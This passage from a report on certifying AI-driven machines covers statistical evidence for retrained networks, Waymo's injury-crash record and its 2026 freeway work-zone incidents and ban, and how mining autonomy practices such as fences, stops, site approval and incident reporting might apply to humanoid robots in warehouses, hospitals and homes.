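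The reduction from 11 million hours to one million depends on the earlier evidence and on the assumption that the true rate can't fall between the two rates being considered. The engineers would have to justify both to a certifier.

Suppose the company retrains the network, and estimates from experience that retraining introduces a serious mistake 5% of the time. The chance of a mistake rises from 0.8% to 5.7%. Even a hundred million hours on the old version would still leave it at 5% or more, because none of those hours tested the new one. To get back to 0.8%, the new version would need about 770,000 hours without an event, which would take 1,000 robots nearly five months.

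The 5% figure therefore needs the most scrutiny. A company could estimate it by recording how often past updates made something worse, including faults found only after release. It could reuse evidence more confidently for parts it hadn't changed, such as the brakes.

### Waymo's record on city streets

Waymo's cars are the best-measured example of machines that rely heavily on trained neural networks. Like haul trucks, they stay inside geofenced areas, but they share the streets with people who have no safety training and carry no beacons.

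By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. In its own analysis, Waymo found 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. The count includes injuries to anyone involved, whoever was at fault. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% less frequent, which matters more for robots than protecting passengers.

The human figure is an estimate of how often ordinary drivers would have crashed over the same distance in the same places. Waymo starts with police crash reports and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It counts the number of vehicles involved in crashes rather than the number of crashes, because when two human drivers collide, the mileage data includes the miles driven by both. It then makes two adjustments.

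NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the human rate to account for them. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%, so the correction doesn't explain most of the difference.

The other is for location. Crashes are more common in dense districts, so Waymo weights each part of a city by how much its own cars drive there. The results vary a lot between cities.

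| Area | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's rate varies much less than the human rate, so the size of the reduction depends largely on the human benchmark. A claim that Waymo is "82% safer" might not hold in a city with safer human drivers.

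Waymo had about 183 injury crashes, enough to estimate the reduction in such crashes fairly precisely. Allowing for chance in that count alone, the reduction is probably between 79% and 85%. Waymo had about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, compared with an expected 58. That is a 95% reduction, but because the count is so small, the true figure could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Waymo says it still hasn't driven far enough to judge deaths separately.

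An outside study supports the main result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024, covering about 50 million driverless miles. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was only 35% in San Francisco, where Waymo's own analysis found the largest reduction in injuries. The two analyses count different crashes, so both could be right.

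The outside study still depends on Waymo for the mileage. US companies must report crashes but not miles, and Waymo was the only one to volunteer its mileage. The institute's president, David Harkey, said the reporting system wasn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

The benchmark includes drunk and exhausted human drivers, so it is suitable for judging whether Waymo improves on present traffic, but not whether its cars match a careful, sober driver. Waymo also pools the miles from all its software versions, because separate estimates would be less precise. This makes the crash record weaker evidence about the latest version. Before each release, Waymo tests the candidate against set criteria and makes a safety case. It uses the crash record to check whether that process works, not to approve new releases.

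A robot maker would struggle to make a similar comparison. Police and state governments have recorded crashes and mileage for decades, but nobody counts how many hours people spend clearing tables or how often they scald a child while doing it.

### Closed freeway lanes

A good record on one kind of road may prove little about another, as freeways show. When Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public, its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov called freeway driving "very easy to learn, but very hard to master", according to eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*.

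In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in six incidents. Neowin's *Waymo recalls self driving software after cars enter closed freeway work zones* reports that on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving and recalled thousands of cars in June for a software fix.

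The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In early November, three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 south of San Francisco, and another car tried to get past police who were holding back traffic.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. It cited "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that earlier restrictions and corrections had not prevented new incidents, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026) reports that Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets, but its cars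 still run on city streets. A second freeway recall, covering 4,488 cars, followed on 19 November, when the remedy was still unfinished.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes, so including freeways would not have made its injury rate look worse, even though cars were driving at speed into places where people were working. A certifier who looked only at crashes would have missed the danger. The department instead counted how often cars entered closures, and could withdraw permission for freeways without stopping the whole service.

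The ban seems justified despite the lack of injuries, because a fix had already failed once and a single mistake could kill a road worker. A mine can keep trucks off a closed road by locking it in the control system, but on a highway each car has to recognise the crew's cones and signs.

Waymo's total mileage will be weak evidence of whether its next fix works, because most of those miles don't include a closure. The number of closures its cars encounter is a better measure. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 of the closures they encounter, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without an entry. It could stage many of these on a test track, where a mistake would not endanger a road crew, and vary the cones, signs and lighting.

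## Which mining practices carry over to foundation-model robots

Operating experience is better evidence where little changes, and mine operators work hard to limit change. Caterpillar (2022) calls a mine ideal for driverless vehicles because haul trucks travel between fixed points on predictable routes. *Adopt or develop?*, from the Australian mining research organisation Mining3, adds that mines have an advantage over city streets because their operators control how many people are on site and train all of them.

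A robot has fewer of these advantages the closer it works to the public. In a fenced warehouse cell with a gate, it works alone. On a shared factory or hospital floor, it works among trained staff, though a hospital also has patients and visitors. In a private home, only the residents manage safety.

The table shows whether each of eight mining practices carries over to these three settings. "Altered" means a practice carries over only with changes. These verdicts are inferences from the mining record and from how the robots work, and nobody has yet checked them by measurement.

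| Practice | What made it work in mines | Fenced cell | Shared floor | Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapped routes with reserved space | One owner controls the roads and updates the map | Carries over | Altered | Fails |
| Keeping people out or giving them beacons | The mine can turn people away | Carries over | Altered | Fails |
| Training everyone on site | The employer decides who may enter | Carries over | Altered | Fails |
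| Independent stop | Standing still is nearly always safe | Altered | Altered | Altered |
| Deliberate restart | A trained person can check the area, and waiting costs only money | Carries over | Altered | Altered |
| Site-specific approval | A site lasts for years and has a responsible operator | Carries over | Carries over | Fails |
| Control of software and map changes | The mine can test an update before installing it | Altered | Altered | Altered |
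| Public incident reports | The law requires reports and a regulator publishes them | Carries over | Carries over | Altered |

### Routes, barriers and training

A warehouse can reserve space inside a cell much as a mine reserves sections of road. If two humanoids need to carry boxes along the same aisle, the control software can let them in one at a time. The reservation controls only where a robot walks, so it doesn't prevent the robot from dropping a box.

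Reservations would still keep two hospital robots from meeting in a doorway. But a nurse pushing a bed will move without one, as the water-cart driver did in 2014, so a robot would have to treat its reservation as binding only on other robots and approach every crossing slowly enough to stop for a person. A home robot can use a map to help find the kitchen, but not to tell whether the way is clear.

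Physical barriers are common beyond mining. *Trust and Safety* (Devitt, Horne and colleagues, 2021), a chapter of Australia's robotics roadmap, mentions developers testing drones inside mesh nets. Most surface mines have weaker barriers than a warehouse fence whose gate stops the robot when opened, because graders and water carts must keep entering the trucks' zone.

Factory staff could wear beacons, but a hospital can't rely on patients and visitors to do so. A robot there could slow down earlier for someone with a beacon, as long as it never took a missing signal to mean that nobody was there. A family could run its robot only while everyone was away, but this wouldn't protect pets left at home, and the robot couldn't care for anyone or help a person cook.

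Training depends on the same control over who is present. The Department of Mines and Petroleum expects everyone on a mine site to know how to recognise a machine that isn't operating as intended. Mines must also assess workers' competence and retrain them when equipment changes. A warehouse can do all of this and a hospital can do it for its staff, but a household can't do it for a toddler or a guest.

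Deciding what to teach workers is also harder. A mine worker can learn a truck's modes and lights, but *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers train most robot foundation models to complete tasks, with little attention to whether people can predict the robots' movements. Someone could work beside such a robot for weeks and still misjudge its next reach. Training for a shared floor should therefore cover safe distances, mode lights and stop buttons, and warn staff against relying on what the robot usually does.

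### Stopping and starting again

An independent stop has to be adapted for a robot that balances, even if the robot works behind a fence. *Built for the Real World* describes how Agility Robotics learned this with Digit, its box-carrying humanoid. The third-generation Digit had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but the robot fell over if communication failed. The company then put a safety controller on board and had the robot come to a controlled stop before its power cuts out.

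A robot's load can also make a sudden stop dangerous. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with a fixed robot arm carrying water. When the controller ignored the liquid's movement, the arm stopped in 0.73 seconds, but the water tilted 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the controller allowed for that movement, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and the water tilted only 5.3 degrees.

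Someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers about 22 centimetres in the extra 0.14 seconds, so the robot has to begin stopping sooner near people. It also has to detect that it is carrying liquid, which a simple distance sensor can't do.

Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* argues that mobile robots should slow down, reroute or pause depending on the situation instead of defaulting to a full emergency stop. This would suit a busy corridor, but each extra option adds a decision that the safety system could get wrong.

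*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) proposes a safety system in which one module produces the robot's final action. That module is small enough for software to prove that it follows its safety rules across large ranges of inputs.

Home robots need safeguards against more than collisions. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) proposes separate monitoring and intervention layers that also consider whether an action suits its context and people's intentions. Sinha and colleagues warn that such safeguards may need an understanding as broad as the robot's own. These safeguards would be much harder to inspect than a haul truck's stop, so a home robot should keep a simple stop as well.

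Restarting is easiest to control in a cell. The warehouse can put the reset button outside the gate, where the person pressing it can see the whole area. On a shared floor, it would be impractical to have someone deliberately restart the robot after every pause. If a robot paused for 30 passers-by an hour and each reset took a minute, it would stand still for half its working time.

A sensible change is to let the robot resume by itself after pausing for a passer-by, provided that separate safety sensors cover everywhere it can reach. Someone would have to restart it after a fault, a lost connection or a stop that a person ordered. In a home, that person should have to press a button on the robot, because a phone app would let a parent restart it from upstairs without seeing a child behind it.

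The task may also need checking again. Tsai and colleagues imagine a robot that is about to move a lamp when it notices that the cord is caught around a glass pitcher. The robot postpones the job and is then interrupted by another task. When it returns to the lamp, its earlier approval may be out of date and it may have forgotten the cord. Tsai and colleagues propose keeping a restriction in force until new evidence shows that it no longer applies. The same rule would have helped in the December 2019 boarding near miss, when the trucks drove off although the system had no information about the people beside them.

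### Approval, updates and incident reports

Some robotics research supports Western Australia's site-by-site approach. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) argues that a claim about a robot should cover one combination of software version, task, body and environment. A claim about "indoor operation" is too broad, because success with one gripper or payload is weak evidence of success with another. Hospitals and warehouses could both follow this approach, since both have managers who can list the robot's tasks and take responsibility for them.

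Inspecting every home would be expensive but possible. At two hours each, 100,000 homes would take 200,000 hours, or nearly 120 working years for one inspector. A bigger problem is that each approval would soon be out of date, since a family might buy a paddling pool or invite a baby to stay the next day. A maker could instead seek approval for a general type of home and have the robot check its surroundings, but that would be product certification with a self-test rather than the site-by-site approval used in mining.

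Change control needs altering everywhere because each retrained version of a network must be tested again, even on tasks the robot could already do. *Physical AI* recommends treating experience as evidence of an ability only after a company has reproduced the results on independent tasks, with different batches of objects and over sustained operation. A warehouse operator can hold back an update until it has seen those results, but a family usually can't judge them, so the maker would have to test each update and release it to a few homes first.

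Devitt and colleagues think frequent updates will make slow, one-off certification impractical, and suggest software that continuously checks whether robots follow the rules. Such software could help in homes, but only for rules that programmers can express and only while the robot is connected.

Of the mining practices, public incident reporting depends least on where the machines work. It could carry over to warehouses and hospitals, though a law would have to require reports of near misses as well as injuries. It might be even more useful there than in mining, because thousands of robots could run the same neural network and repeat the same mistake.

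In homes, most reports would have to come from the maker's own recordings, which raises a privacy problem. Sinha and colleagues mention a robot vacuum cleaner that recorded a woman on the toilet in 2020. A maker could report the type of contact, the force and the software version, and release video only with the household's consent. It should also publish the hours its robots spent near people.

The four practices that fail in homes all rely on someone controlling the place where the machine works. The practices that can be adapted rely more on the machine, its maker and the law, so they are most worth developing for home robots.

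### An approval file for a warehouse humanoid

Suppose a warehouse wants two humanoids to move plastic boxes from shelves to a conveyor inside a fenced cell. A mine operator would probably start from the project management plan in the 2015 code, which has nine sections and five appendices. The draft below uses invented details and keeps that structure, but drops mining matters such as blasting.

| Heading | What the warehouse would write |
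|---|---|
| 1. Introduction and limitations | The robots move closed boxes weighing up to 15 kg. They don't handle glass, open boxes or anything on the floor. |
| 2. Project overview | A plan of the cell, a timetable, and the names of the responsible manager and the supplier's engineer |
| 3. Functionality | Where each robot may walk, what its lights mean, and every task that brings a person into the cell |
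| 4. Control system | An on-board safety controller that the neural network can't override, a gate that stops both robots, and a log of every stop |
| 5. Operations plan | One robot at a time in the aisle, limits on lighting and floor conditions, and a supervisor for each shift |
| 6. Commissioning, maintenance and inspection | Trials with empty boxes and then full ones, stop tests, and daily checks of the gate and sensors |
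| 7. General safety plan | A risk assessment for each task, approval of changes to the robots, map or boxes, and dates for audits |
| 8. Training and competence | A practical test for people who enter the cell, a briefing for everyone else, and a first month with one robot on one shift |
| 9. Investigating failures | Who preserves the recordings, and how the supplier reconstructs what the network received and did |
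| 10. Neural network (new) | The version, the tests it has passed, the instructions it may receive, who may retrain it, and the version to go back to |
| Appendices | Drawings, the full risk assessment, the emergency plan, inspection checklists and test procedures |

The tenth section has no counterpart in the mining plan because haul trucks follow written rules. It would probably limit the robot to a few stored instructions, such as "move the next box to the conveyor". Otherwise, anyone who could type an instruction could give the robot a task that nobody had tested.

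Rescuing a fallen robot needs particular care in Section 3, because someone has to kneel beside a heavy machine that may still have power, much as truck operators had to walk up to stranded trucks. The cell could have a key without which neither robot can move. The person going in would take the key in with them, so nobody outside could restart the robots by mistake.

The fence must also allow for a robot falling over. A robot 1.7 metres tall might reach 2.2 metres from its feet if it fell with its arms stretched out. The warehouse could keep the robots at least that far from the fence, or build a fence strong enough to stop a falling robot.

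For the stop tests in section 6, the warehouse could follow Gill-Lakhowal (2026), who recommends in *Physical AI Safety* withdrawing a robot's permission to act at random points and comparing its response with an approved plan. By the rule of three, 300 stops without a fall would show with 95% confidence that no more than about 1 in 100 stops ends in a fall. A robot that stopped 50 times a shift could still fall about once every two shifts. That rate might be acceptable inside a fence, but it would be far too high for a robot working beside a person.

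Much of this resembles what Agility Robotics already does. According to *Agility's Humanoid Deployment Process*, the company first recreates the job at its own site. It then cordons off and maps an area at the customer's site and trains a local team. Test laboratories recognised by the US workplace-safety agency have inspected and passed cells containing its humanoid, Digit. The pilot ends with 90 days of data on the robot's return on investment. An approval file would also need records from those 90 days of falls, dropped boxes, unexpected stops and every gate opening.

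An insurer might also want to read the file. Jonathan Hurst of Agility told Stacker that insurers need a way to understand the risk they are underwriting, and that an agreed industry standard would be the best way to do that.

### Whether robots should start behind fences

Agility intends to move beyond fenced cells in stages. It plans to deploy its next robot in 2027, which should share a floor with workers while keeping a safe distance. Retail and health care would follow, and eventually homes. Western Australia similarly advised mines to start small and simple, and Bain's *Technology Report* draws the same lesson from self-driving cars.

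*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) defines its stages by evidence rather than by place. Developers begin with recorded or simulated data, then run the hardware with harmless materials and conservative limits. Next, experts supervise limited tasks, with stopping conditions fixed in advance and enough repetitions to reveal ordinary failures. Developers then introduce faults on purpose, such as sensors that disagree. Only after that should the machine run unattended for longer or have more freedom. These stages are more useful to a certifier than a list of places because they specify what a developer must test before moving on.

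Agility's experience is a good reason to start robots behind fences. When a robot loses communication and falls over in a fenced cell, the company loses some equipment and learns from the failure, but in a home the robot could land on a child. Hurst thinks household humanoids are more than ten years away, partly because of unpredictable children, pets and wet floors. Agility sells to warehouses, so it has a commercial interest in putting them before homes, but the danger he describes is real.

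Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to begin leaving safety cages within 18 months, well before the safety rules are ready. He quotes Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit, who wants makers to show how each failure leads to an improvement. Humanoid companies are apparently about a decade behind self-driving car companies in building systems to do this. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety, with less attention to standards and cybersecurity.

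1X Technologies has taken the opposite route with NEO, a humanoid designed for homes. Its founder, Bernt Børnich, told a podcast from NVIDIA that robots "have to live and learn among us" if they are to be careful around a pet or hold a door for an elderly person. Contrary Research, which writes about technology companies for investors, explains the reasoning behind this. Industrial jobs are too narrow to teach general ability, whereas homes could give robots the variety that internet text gave language models. 1X is open about the cost. "There will be mistakes", it warned early customers in a statement quoted by itcanthink, in *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?*

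Fences also remove much of the reason to buy a general-purpose robot. The humanoids in the approval file could in principle do many jobs, but they are approved for only one. Agility refers some customers to a fixed arm or a wheeled robot because it would suit the job better. Its chief executive, Peggy Johnson, said that the real market opportunity lies outside the cell, according to OODA Loop's *Safety still the main hurdle for humanoid robot industry, says Agility CEO*.

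The strongest objection to fences is that work done inside them gives little evidence about safety in homes. A thousand robots working 2,000 hours a year in cells would accumulate two million hours in a year without encountering a toddler. Sinha and colleagues' examples of household dangers include handing uncut blueberries to an infant, leaving a blanket on a heater and mixing bleach with ammonia. None of these would come up while moving boxes. The mining record doesn't show how a machine would fare among the public either, because even the trucks' wider use in mixed fleets involved trained workers.

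Robots probably do need experience of homes, as 1X argues, but that doesn't mean a strong robot should gain all of it by acting among families. Unlike a language model's mistakes in training, a robot's could scald someone, and children can't agree to take part in an experiment. Companies can gather some of the data from people who record themselves doing chores. They can also have robots practise in mock rooms, which Physical Intelligence found to be a fair substitute for real homes when measuring whether its robots finished their tasks.

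Companies can also recreate household dangers in fenced test areas. Tsai and colleagues propose testing how a robot stops, using containers of water and a padded moving obstacle, while varying the load, the floor's grip and the space available. They would reserve some combinations for the final test, keeping them out of development. A maker could run thousands of such encounters with a child-sized dummy. Sinha and colleagues agree that most safety evidence will have to come from simulations and other controlled tests, because testing dangerous situations in the real world is unsafe. Making the tests realistic enough is hard, since a dummy won't suddenly grab the robot's arm as a child might.

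Deployment could also start with the robots that can do the least harm. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci et al., 2026) compares robots that keep learning with a playground, whose builders can't prevent every fall and so limit the height and soften the ground. By the same reasoning, a light, weak robot with a soft covering could reasonably enter homes before a strong one, if it had no access to knives, medicines or hot pans. Mines never had this option because a useful haul truck weighs hundreds of tonnes.

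Widening a robot's approval in stages is therefore the better approach, but time spent working behind a fence shouldn't be enough to qualify it for the next stage. Before a robot enters a new setting, it should pass tests of the dangers there, and the first trials should be small and supervised. A certifier also needs the power to withdraw approval for one task or place without stopping the whole fleet, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways but left its cars on city streets.
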